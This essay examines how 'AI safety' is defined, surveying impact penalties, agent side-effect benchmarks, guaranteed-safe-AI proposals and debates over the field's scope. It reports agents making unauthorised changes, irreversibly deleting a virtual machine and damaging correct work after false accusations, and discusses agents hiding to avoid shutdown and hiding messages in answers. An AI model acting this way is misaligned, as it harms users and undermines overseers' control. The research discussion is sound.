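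The designer must also choose how to measure the difference from the baseline. One early measure depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so breaking one vase incurred the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. With two vases there are four possible states, since each can be whole or broken. Breaking one vase puts two of these states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75.

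Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. They chose these goals at random, and as few as five were enough in their simulations. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so avoiding damage tends to preserve options even for goals nobody has written down.

Their method penalises gains in an agent's ability as well as losses, which links side effects to control. Suppose an agent expects its operators to shut it down, but it could hide in the factory instead. Hiding would leave it better able to pursue almost every goal than shutdown would, so penalising any change in ability discourages hiding, while penalising only losses would not. The simplest version of the method still failed a test in which the agent had to leave its off switch alone, because that version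 looked only one step ahead and underestimated the effect of disabling the switch.

These experiments used tiny simulated grids where the agents could do little except move in four directions. Relative reachability requires an average over all possible states, and a real office has far too many states to list. Krakovna and colleagues presented their work as some necessary ingredients of a solution, and its lasting contribution is probably its catalogue of ways a sensible-looking penalty can go wrong.

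### Side effects in office work

Tests of today's agents often use a more direct standard, which is whether the user authorised each change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has permitted, and any other change counts as "collateral damage". For example, an agent might answer a customer's email correctly but also comment on a related internal ticket that nobody mentioned.

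Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that counted as successful. The 12.8 per cent figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked what the user meant, so there was not always a real goal to achieve. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1 per cent.

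Ambiguity was the biggest problem. The agents had instructions to ask when a request was unclear, but in 38.8 per cent of the ambiguous cases they made a change without asking. Such an agent behaves like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game, since it acts on a guess when it could easily have asked a short question.

Success at the task was a poor guide to side effects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached their goals about equally often, in 88.1 and 87.6 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent. The tasks deliberately contained traps, so an ordinary office should not expect these rates. The rates also include breaches of permission regardless of how much harm each would do. Some mistakes, such as an unnecessary comment on a ticket, are minor, but others are serious. In the tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5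 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine on a cloud computing service.

Greater obedience would not prevent all such damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that when people falsely accused agents of mistakes in correct work, the agents damaged the work in up to 60 per cent of runs. Weaker models tended to confess to the supposed error and then "fix" it, while stronger ones often did the damage even after finding evidence that the work was right. The agents accepted correction readily, as a controllable system should, but the people correcting them were wrong. It would have been safer to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence, which keeps the decision with the user and gives them a chance to notice the mistake.

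## Where the two meanings overlap and where they part

An economist who forecasts which jobs machines will take over and a programmer who installs a filter on a chatbot can both say that they work on AI safety. The economist's work fits only the research agenda meaning, and the programmer's fits only the engineering meaning.

The table applies both meanings to these and seven other cases. An activity counts as AI safety under the agenda meaning if it is meant to answer the kind of question on the 2015 list, and under the engineering meaning if it produces or operates a safety mechanism.

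| Case | Agenda meaning | Engineering meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which jobs machines will take over | Yes | No |
| Liability law for self-driving cars | Yes, as a research question | Only through the precautions it encourages |
| Formally verified operating-system kernel | Yes, as an advance in verification | Yes, if an AI system runs on it |
| Design that does not resist shutdown | Yes | Yes, once somebody builds it |
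| Routine output filter on a chatbot | No | Yes |
| Argument that capable agents seek resources | Yes | No, though it identifies a hazard |
| Bias audit | Yes, if it develops or tests a method | Yes, if somebody can act on the result |
| Training method that makes a model safer and more capable | Yes | Yes, if it reduces the risk in use |
| Decision to delay a release | No | Yes, if the delay limits harm |

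Job forecasting comes first on the 2015 list, but a forecast doesn't limit what any machine can do. A government might use one to retrain clerks before they lose their jobs, but this wouldn't change how the software that replaced them behaves.

Liability law is harder to classify. Russell and colleagues ask which legal framework would best realise the safety benefits of self-driving cars, and whether existing internet law should cover AI. A law that makes manufacturers pay for crashes may lead a manufacturer to fit a second set of brakes. The brakes are the safety mechanism, and the law is a reason to fit them. System-safety engineers would probably count the law as a safety mechanism too, because they think a machine's safety depends partly on its surroundings.

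Russell and colleagues suggest building AI systems on top of verified software such as the seL4 kernel, the core program that shares out a computer's memory and processor among all the others. The kernel can stop one faulty program in a robot from overwriting another, but the same protection in a cash register with no AI is just good engineering. It does nothing about bad goals, because it would run a badly designed cleaning program just as reliably as a good one.

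Designing AI systems to accept shutdown fits both meanings most easily. Researchers can study it as a mathematical problem, and engineers can install any solution the researchers find.

A programmer who installs a standard filter limits harm without learning anything new, whereas a researcher who compares ten filters to find out why attackers get past them is doing safety research. The argument that capable agents will seek resources, whatever their goals, doesn't limit harm by itself, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini class it as non-empirical research on harms, alongside lists of the ways AI could hurt people. An engineer might use the argument to identify a hazard, then cap how much money an agent can spend.

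A bias audit might check whether hiring software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Developing a new audit method is research, but repeating an existing one is routine. An audit works as a safeguard only if someone can repair or withdraw the software afterwards. An engineer who limits "harm" to death, injury and physical damage would not count bias audits as AI safety.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard to classify because it does two things at once. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this is useful because people can judge a complex answer more easily than write one. The method makes a model more robust in the 2015 sense, since the model does more of what its users want.

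An engineer also has to consider what happens once a model is in use. If a model gives dangerous advice in 4 of every 1,000 conversations, a new method might reduce this to 1. But if the improved model attracts ten times as many conversations, the total amount of dangerous advice rises to 2.5 times its old level, even though each conversation is less likely to contain it.

In the engineering sense, delaying a release is a procedural safeguard if the developers use the time to find and repair faults, but not if they delay only for commercial reasons, such as launching in the Christmas shopping season. A delay is not itself research, though researchers could study the policy question of when companies ought to delay.

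### Inquiry and artefact

Russell told CNN (2023) that there has always been confusion between AI as a discipline and "the artifacts that it produces". The same confusion affects AI safety. One way to avoid it is to ask whether the work produces an answer, which makes it research, or an artefact such as a filter, a brake or a procedure for stopping a release, which makes it engineering.

Once a mathematician has proved a theorem about lift brakes, nobody needs to prove it again, but every lift still needs its own brake. In AI safety, researchers could likewise finish a line of inquiry while most of the engineering remained to be done.

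### Benefit and the absence of harm

Suppose self-driving cars could replace every ordinary car in the United States overnight and halve road deaths from 40,000 to 20,000 a year. Delaying them for a year would forgo that benefit, and 20,000 more people would die. Yet releasing them would look terrible if we counted only the harm that AI causes, because 20,000 people a year would die in crashes involving AI, up from almost none.

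An engineer doesn't have to reject the cars for that reason, because people usually judge whether a risk is acceptable by comparing it with the benefits and the alternatives. But the engineer starts with a machine that somebody proposes to use. AI safety as a research agenda can also include asking who would gain from the machine, what would happen to taxi drivers, and whether some machines, such as autonomous weapons, should exist at all.

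### Unread answers and lucky machines

If researchers answered every question on the 2015 list and published the answers, but nobody who builds or regulates AI ever read them, the programme would have succeeded completely as inquiry. But no safety engineering would have been done, and every AI system would be as dangerous as before.

Researchers can answer all of the agenda's questions and still fail to achieve its purpose. Russell and colleagues focused on "delivering AI that is beneficial to society", which unread answers do not do. They could object that their policy questions include how to judge whether a policy is enforceable and likely to be adopted, so a complete set of answers would include advice on getting the answers used. But someone would still have to persuade governments to act on them.

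Suppose a company builds a very capable machine without any safety research, testing or safeguards. By chance, its goals suit people perfectly, and it works for thirty years without harming anyone. Nobody practised AI safety in either meaning, but one might still call the machine safe, since it was never going to hurt anybody. Under Varshney's definition, which requires less uncertainty as well as less risk, the machine was not safe when the company switched it on, because nobody then had any reason to trust it. His definition seems better for people deciding whether to use a machine, because they can act only on what they know at the time.

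Showing that a machine is safe takes a long test record, because a short one could be due to luck. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. This is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of completing a million miles without a failure. That chance falls to 5 per cent only after about three million miles. Even then, Dalrymple and colleagues point out, the result might not last, because human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

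### Does engineering depend on the agenda?

If people don't want to rely on luck, somebody has to design safety mechanisms, and somebody has to decide what the mechanisms should prevent. This suggests an argument that engineering depends on the research agenda:

1. A safety mechanism enforces a specification, written or unwritten, of what a system may do.
2. Engineers can prove or test that a mechanism enforces its specification, but no proof shows that the specification is good.
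3. Working out a good specification requires research into what people want and what harms them, and this research belongs to the agenda.
4. Engineering alone therefore cannot make AI safe.

The history of bridges gives the argument some support. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too, but a bridge built exactly to specification can still collapse if the theory behind it is poor.

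An engineer can reply that people routinely manage hazards without a complete specification. A lift designer needs to know that the lift must not fall, but doesn't need a theory of everything its passengers want. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) makes a similar point with a design called the black-box simplex architecture. A capable but poorly understood program controls a machine, and a simple, trusted program serves as a backup. A monitor checks only whether the trusted program could still rescue the machine a couple of steps later. If not, the trusted program takes over while there is still time.

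For example, suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, the monitor checks it every half-second, and the trusted program needs 2 metres to stop it. When the robot is 4 metres from the wall, two more half-second steps will leave it 2 metres away, which is just enough. At 3.5 metres, they would leave it only 1.5 metres away, so the trusted program takes over and brakes. Nobody has to specify what the robot should do when it is far from a wall.

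Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, gave similar advice to a United States Senate forum. He said that "safe" was too general and ill-defined a requirement. He proposed that developers instead have to prove that their systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers or revealing classified information. He called these conditions "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

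The engineer's reply is convincing against anyone who thinks safety work must wait for a full account of human values. Inquiry is still needed, because somebody had to decide that hitting the wall was bad, and the robot may do harm in ways nobody has thought of. But engineers do much of this inquiry themselves when they identify hazards, so the third premise is wrong, because the inquiry doesn't all belong to the research agenda.

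The engineering of safety mechanisms depends more on research when a machine has more uses. People have long known how lifts kill passengers, but they are still learning how a chatbot might harm a lonely person who talks to it every night.

### Making AI safe and making safe AI

Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to other safety researchers, calls "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap", because it means taking AI systems as given and trying to make them safe afterwards. He doubts this will work, and compares it to trying to make whatever is inside an alien spaceship that has landed on Earth safe for humanity. He wants researchers to build AI systems that are "safe by construction", which would require the whole field of AI to become more like aviation and nuclear power. His interview with London Futurists is titled *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*.

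One of his examples of safe AI is a "formal oracle", a system that only chooses the next mathematically valid step in a proof. It can report only what follows from the information people give it, so it has no way to lie to or manipulate them. He thinks such a system could still be very valuable.

Russell's contrast is about when designers address safety, so it differs from the distinction between research and engineering. Adding a filter to a finished chatbot is an attempt to make AI safe, while designing a machine from the start to accept shutdown is an attempt to make safe AI. Both are engineering, and researchers can study either.

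He goes too far when he says that people who design a system properly "don't have to do any testing". Aircraft manufacturers design planes carefully and still test them, partly because a design assumption may be wrong. He himself pointed out in 2015 that nobody can prove a specification is the right one, which is another reason to test.

### "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI"

The two meanings are closest in the 2024 paper that Russell and Tegmark wrote with David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and 13 others. It sets out a research agenda that aims to produce machines that come with a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues define the AI safety problem as ensuring that AI systems do not act in harmful or dangerous ways, and they leave out most of the social benefits on the 2015 list. They also accept that technical solutions will not be enough unless people implement them everywhere.

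Their design has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions would affect the world.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to translate an old program from C into Rust, a newer language that prevents many security errors. The specification requires the new program to do the same things as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the inputs the program will receive and what an attacker could do. A language model writes the translation, and the company uses it only if the verifier confirms that it meets the specification. Finding a proof may be extremely hard,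 but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one.

Engineers don't have to understand the language model, because nothing it produces takes effect without the verifier's approval. The design therefore counts as both making AI safe, since the model inside may be as strange as the alien spaceship, and making safe AI, since engineers build the complete system to be safe from the start.

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, such as "Leave less than a gram of dirt on the floor." A robot that had met this specification would have no reason to take extreme measures to do better, whereas a robot told to "collect as much dirt as possible" could always collect more.

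The guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that the system meets its specification for *n* steps according to that model. The system will then meet it in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This minimum falls towards zero as *n* grows, as does the chance that a machine stays safe through thousands of redesigns. One remedy is to approve a system for a limited time, then switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

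Dalrymple and colleagues also see political advantages. Regulators and the public could read a specification and object to it, which they cannot do with a developer's private judgement. Certificates might help countries that distrust each other reach agreements, just as being able to check on other countries' nuclear activities has helped with nuclear treaties.

### The main objections

Critics doubt that anyone can produce a good enough world model. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the design has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong and why.

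*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the gap with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

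Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true. A proof may also make weak assumptions look more trustworthy than they are.

Some of the sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that to know what a new virus would do to people, researchers would have to simulate years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

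Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers that a guarantee does not require such detailed predictions. A checker could test only whether any protein from the virus might help it enter a human cell, and stop the DNA from being made if so. This would also block some helpful gene therapies. Accepting such false alarms is sensible, but the approach works only if entering a cell is the only danger or the checker covers the others too.

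A capable AI system might also hide a message in a correct answer. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give or withhold that answer, which conveys at most one bit, much as in Yampolskiy's safe questions.

The most damaging objection comes from a reader of Ammann's essay who had attended the workshop where the paper took shape. The reader complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She thinks it suits electricity grids and supply chains better, and says it is not a complete answer to the risks of AI. Protecting a power grid from attack would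 be very valuable, but people would still not know whether the chatbots they use are safe.

### From proposal to practice

The same reader called the approach "vaporware", meaning software that people announce but never deliver. A defender replied in early 2025 that the paper was less than a year old and that several funders were paying for projects that should test it. One funder was ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when he wrote the paper. The defender conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

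Ammann reports that the share of problems AI systems could solve in one collection of formal mathematics rose from 26 to 63 per cent within a year. Systems that are better at proving things help greatly with tasks such as translating C into Rust, where people can often say exactly what they want. They help less with a household robot, because the hard part is defining harm and predicting what the people in the house will do.

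In 2026 the Singapore Consensus still listed verification as a research priority, while for AI agents its companion report recommended precautions that engineers can take without a proof.

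## Arguments over how the field should be defined

Most arguments over the definition of "AI safety" are about a field of research. How the field is defined influences what its members read, who reviews their papers, who gets grants and whom governments consult. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, regardless of what people mean by the phrase now, a method called conceptual engineering.

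### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, which holds that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The kind of harm makes no difference, so research on chatbots that insult people counts as AI safety just as much as research on chatbots that explain how to make a bioweapon.

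They compare this with two narrower definitions. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

| Research project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
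|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out why hiring software favours men | Yes | No | Yes, if it uses safety-engineering methods |
| Detecting unusual inputs to today's models | Yes | Only if it also helps against future catastrophes | Yes |
| Asking whether capable agents would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Designing new forms of political representation that use AI | No | No | No |

All three conceptions define a research field, so they are rival versions of the agenda meaning. Even the Engineering Conception differs from the engineering meaning, because it concerns how researchers work, and a programmer who installs a standard filter isn't doing research. Unlike the 2015 agenda, the Safety Conception leaves out work that aims only at benefits, such as the project on political representation.

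Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave out research on whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately, and on how to do justice to people whom a system has already harmed. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a woman a mortgage, research on preventing further wrongful refusals counts as AI safety under their definition, but research on what the bank owes her does not.

These limits depend on what counts as harm. A political philosopher might say that living under a power nobody can challenge is itself a harm. On that view, research on legitimacy would be AI safety after all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety researchers usually assume that an outcome is harmful and that people can measure it. But researchers often disagree about both points, and the Safety Conception does not settle them.

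### The concept people profess and the concept they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many researchers to endorse the Safety Conception when asked, but they argue that the same researchers often apply a narrower one. Following the philosopher Sally Haslanger, they distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are using, from the operative concept, which determines what they do. For example, if a club says it welcomes everyone who loves music but rejects every drummer who applies, its manifest rule is to admit music lovers and its operative rule is to admit only those who don't play the drums.

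Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence is mainly what people in the field write about it. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks". The Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, says the foremost reason it exists is that powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced "technical AGI safety research" with the worry that machines much more intelligent than people might pursue conflicting goals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take him to be describing the whole field under another name.

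That reading of Ngo is doubtful, because he may have written "AGI safety" to leave room for other kinds of safety. Statements of purpose are also weak evidence of the concept people use in practice. Stronger evidence would be whether reviewers and funders reject work on bias because they don't consider it safety. The published research is a partial test, since it shows what people have managed to publish as AI safety.

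### What the published research contains

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh systematically reviewed this research in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They refined the search with terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal. This gave 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including the 2015 priorities.

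They screened the titles and abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers. As they read, they tagged each paper with keywords, then used these to group the papers by risk and by method.

The most common of the eight kinds of risk they identified was noise and outliers, such as blurred photographs that cause an image classifier to fail. It was followed by a lack of monitoring, and then by systems with the wrong requirements. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included work on machines that tamper with their own rewards and the papers that dealt directly with existential risk. The most common method was to develop an algorithm and test it. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, and relatively few reported tests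 of robots in the real world.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the work of older safety disciplines and that existential risk should not define it. They fear that defining the field that way could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. They want the field to accept many motives and methods, and they say that existential risk should remain a significant part of it.

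Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is good evidence that much safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but weaker evidence of how large that share is. The search term "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning. They acknowledge that the search also missed many preprints and all the online forums where people discuss existential risk.

A later review, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), defined AI safety much more narrowly. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. It counted a paper as AI safety only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put general robustness research in a separate class. A paper on robustness to blurred photographs would therefore fall into Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's largest group but would not count as AI safety under this definition.

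Only 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, deceptive models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Almost three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses or training them to behave well. Such work can serve several purposes. For example, a researcher might study a model's inner workings to prevent extinction or to find out why it misreads X-rays. The Catastrophic Conception seems to describe the field's public statements better than its conference papers.

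### What holds the field together

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good concept of AI safety should both explain why the field's central projects belong together and help reduce the harm AI causes.

The first dispute is over whether AI safety is a single field. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would seek power and a programmer who writes software to detect unusual inputs have little in common except the aim of preventing harm. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of the programmer's work, and the Engineering Conception would exclude the philosopher's.

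Different harms can also have the same cause. A language model may produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because of the text it learned from, so it would be odd to study the two problems in separate fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any narrower definition would hide such connections, and that a broader one would add projects unrelated to preventing harm.

This part of their case is fairly convincing. Medicine includes surgeons, chemists and statisticians, who are united well enough by the aim of treating illness. But people can share an aim and have little to learn from one another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count environmental damage from training AI as a harm, so by their definition a chemist who develops a cleaner coolant for data centres would be an AI safety researcher. That is fine as a classification, but it is a poor guide to what she should read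 or who should review her work, which were among their reasons for caring about the boundary.

Their case against the Engineering Conception is weaker, because it is unclear who holds that view. Their main example is a paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who recommend an approach inspired by system safety. But Weidinger and colleagues hope this approach will help ethics and safety researchers work together, which is almost the opposite of excluding people.

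Safety engineers also tend to define safety in terms of harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what its makers intend, because the intention may itself be harmful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that an Engineering Conception that required only harm prevention would be no different from their own conception. If they are right, many safety engineers in effect agree with them about what safety means.

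### Three imaginary research communities

To show that their definition would also reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and governments consult the people who know most about preventing it. The community in the Catastrophic Scenario considers only catastrophes from future systems, while the one in the Engineering Scenario recognizes only engineers and engineering methods. Both restricted communities automatically pass over some useful projects and experts, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect them to prevent less harm.

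If everyone judges merit correctly, the best choice from a whole list cannot be worse than the best choice from part of it. But the Safe Scenario assumes good judgement without explaining how to get it.

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. One would certainly save 50 lives by catching errors in software that recommends drug doses. The other has a small chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people, and it is the better choice if that chance is above 1 in 20,000. Two reviewers can both judge the second project on its merits and still disagree about its value. A reviewer who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 expects it to save 1,000 lives, while one who puts it at 1 in a million expects it to save one.

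Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophes would lose priority. They answer that it would still come first if it had the most merit, though they suspect it does not. This is fair in principle, but they also say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, and reviewers may favour projects whose results they can check. Research on catastrophes could then lose priority even if nobody had shown that it was less valuable. A funder could reserve some money for it, but that would break the Safe Scenario's rule.

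Defining the field narrowly also causes problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two papers that report similar experiments on present systems, only one of which claims that the results will help with future ones. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that paper counts as AI safety, even though the experiments are equally good. This favours researchers who already accept the Catastrophic Conception, because they are the most likely to make such claims.

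The comparison also assumes that people outside the field go unheard. If governments asked one group of experts about bias and another about extinction, a narrow definition of AI safety would not stop either group from being heard. The case for the broad definition is therefore strongest where governments and companies use "AI safety" as their general name for work on the harms of AI.

### Safe in name only

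If the field is defined by its aims, research can count as AI safety without making anything safer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "safety-washing" to mean developers talking about safety while resisting effective regulation, and they think the Catastrophic Conception makes this easier. Ren and colleagues' 2024 paper *Safetywashing* describes a different practice, which Fearnley and Habli warn of, where improvements in general abilities are presented as improvements in safety.

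A safety test might ask a model which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A model that knows more chemistry will score higher, so a company could report better "safety" just by training a larger model. A broad definition of AI safety may make this easier, because it gives the company more kinds of safety to choose from.

Another difficulty, according to research from 2026, is that safety tests often give conflicting results. Researchers can compare two tests by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. If one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, the correlation is 0.6.

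*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this method to 56 benchmarks, or standard tests. Benchmarks for the same capability consistently ranked models similarly, but among benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations between rankings were frequently near or below zero. This doesn't prove the tests are bad, because something like bias may have several distinct parts.

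*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In a sample of seven models, two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02, so the apparent trade-off was probably due to chance in the small sample. One of the four benchmarks had a correlation of +0.72 with a separate test, but both measured whether models comply with harmful requests.

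Wang and colleagues also checked whether agents' safety scores were related to their success at tasks. After accounting for the models' general knowledge, they found no remaining relationship for any of the three benchmarks they could check broadly. This is mildly reassuring about safetywashing in Ren's sense, though a sample this small could easily miss a real relationship.

A company that reports one good safety score may have made a real but narrow improvement, or it may have picked a flattering test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends following safety engineers, who first connect what people value to something measurable and then estimate how likely and how serious harm would be.

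Harding and Kirk-Giannini could rightly reply that defining a field does not imply that its research succeeds, since unsuccessful cancer research is still cancer research. But their proposal then relies entirely on reviewers' judgements to separate good work from bad, and the disagreement between benchmarks suggests that reviewers often lack good evidence for those judgements.

### The case for a narrower name

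People who worry most about extinction often oppose the broad definition. In Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Yudkowsky argues that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans with AI are different problems that need different thinking, and so should have different names. He also guesses that AI bias researchers are broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to destroy that work.

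Yudkowsky presents this as a guess and gives no evidence of the motive. The guess doesn't fit Harding and Kirk-Giannini or Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who all include extinction in the field. But a broader definition could weaken work to prevent extinction even if nobody intended that.

Albergotti suggests two ways this could happen. One is overload, since no agency or profession can deal with every effect of AI. The other is political. If the same label covers bioweapons and the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures, people who dislike "woke AI" may turn against both. After Google's Gemini depicted America's founding fathers as Black, advocates worried that such incidents would damage the whole safety movement. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested that people name the specific problem they are worried about, such as deepfakes.

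Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed with this account. She said that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined AI safety broadly, and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023 to technical problems with future advanced systems. Albergotti, by contrast, said that for most of the previous decade a small group used the term for catastrophic risks. The two may have had different groups of people in mind. The history doesn't show which definition would work better now.

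Overload is a good reason to have specialists, but a broad field can have specialists too, just as a general hospital can have a heart clinic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini invite the objection by recommending that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. This recommendation does not follow from their definition, and merging the teams might make it harder to tell who is responsible for what.

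The political objection is harder to answer and to test. Under Silva and Oduro's narrow definition, safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, so arguments over the label didn't prevent rapid growth. But very little of that research was directly about catastrophe, and nobody knows how much research on catastrophe there would have been under a narrower label.

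Critch and Krueger use the term "AI existential safety" for work against extinction, which leaves "AI safety" free for broader use. They argue that the two subjects are connected, since a technique that stops a driverless car from killing a pedestrian might also work on far more powerful systems. If it fails on them, it could give people false confidence. Problems of fairness and accountability often pose no direct threat to anyone's body or property, so people tend not to call them safety problems. But they could threaten human survival if unjust or reckless institutions governed very powerful AI.

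Critch and Krueger did not limit their 29 research directions to work that is only about safety, and they expect researchers to pursue many of them for unrelated reasons. They also say that leaving out other social problems is not a judgement about how important those problems are.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. But "AI existential safety" can name a purpose that people in several disciplines share. It also gives Yudkowsky the separate name he wants without taking one away from anyone else. However, people who adopt it would lose the respectability that, according to Krueger, the broader label brought.

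### Safe enough and still useful

Some people who fear extinction from AI dislike the word "safety". A machine that does nothing is perfectly safe, so a field named after safety might count building one as a success. They would call a system safe if the probability of disaster is low enough and the system is still useful, especially for ending the most dangerous period of AI development.

One proposed threshold is a chance of no more than 50 per cent that using the system would kill more than a billion people. Its supporters mean it as a test of how well people understand the problem. They think that a sufficiently powerful system built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that anyone who could reduce the chance to 50 per cent could probably reduce it much further. The threshold would be absurd as a standard for releasing a product, since a system that only just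 met it would have an expected death toll of at least 500 million.

That last claim is a guess, and ordinary engineering gives some reason to doubt it. A parachute that opens half the time may need much more work before it opens 999 times in 1,000.

The usefulness requirement is the stronger part of the proposal. Engineers already weigh risks against benefits, and the 2015 priorities included making AI beneficial. The Safety Conception covers only harm, which is reasonable for defining a research field, but a developer deciding whether to release a system also needs to know what people would lose without it.

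### Ethics researchers who reject the safety frame

A broad definition would make many ethics researchers safety researchers, and Silva and Oduro's criticism shows why some might reject that label. They argue that the scope of "safety" determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he represented all of humanity. Silva and Oduro also accept Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's claim that many of the safety movement's ideas can be traced to eugenics.

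*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests a reply by distinguishing a general concept from people's particular conceptions of it. For example, people may all value justice but disagree about what is just. Criticism of the movement's ideas may therefore discredit one conception of AI safety without discrediting the aim of preventing harm from AI.

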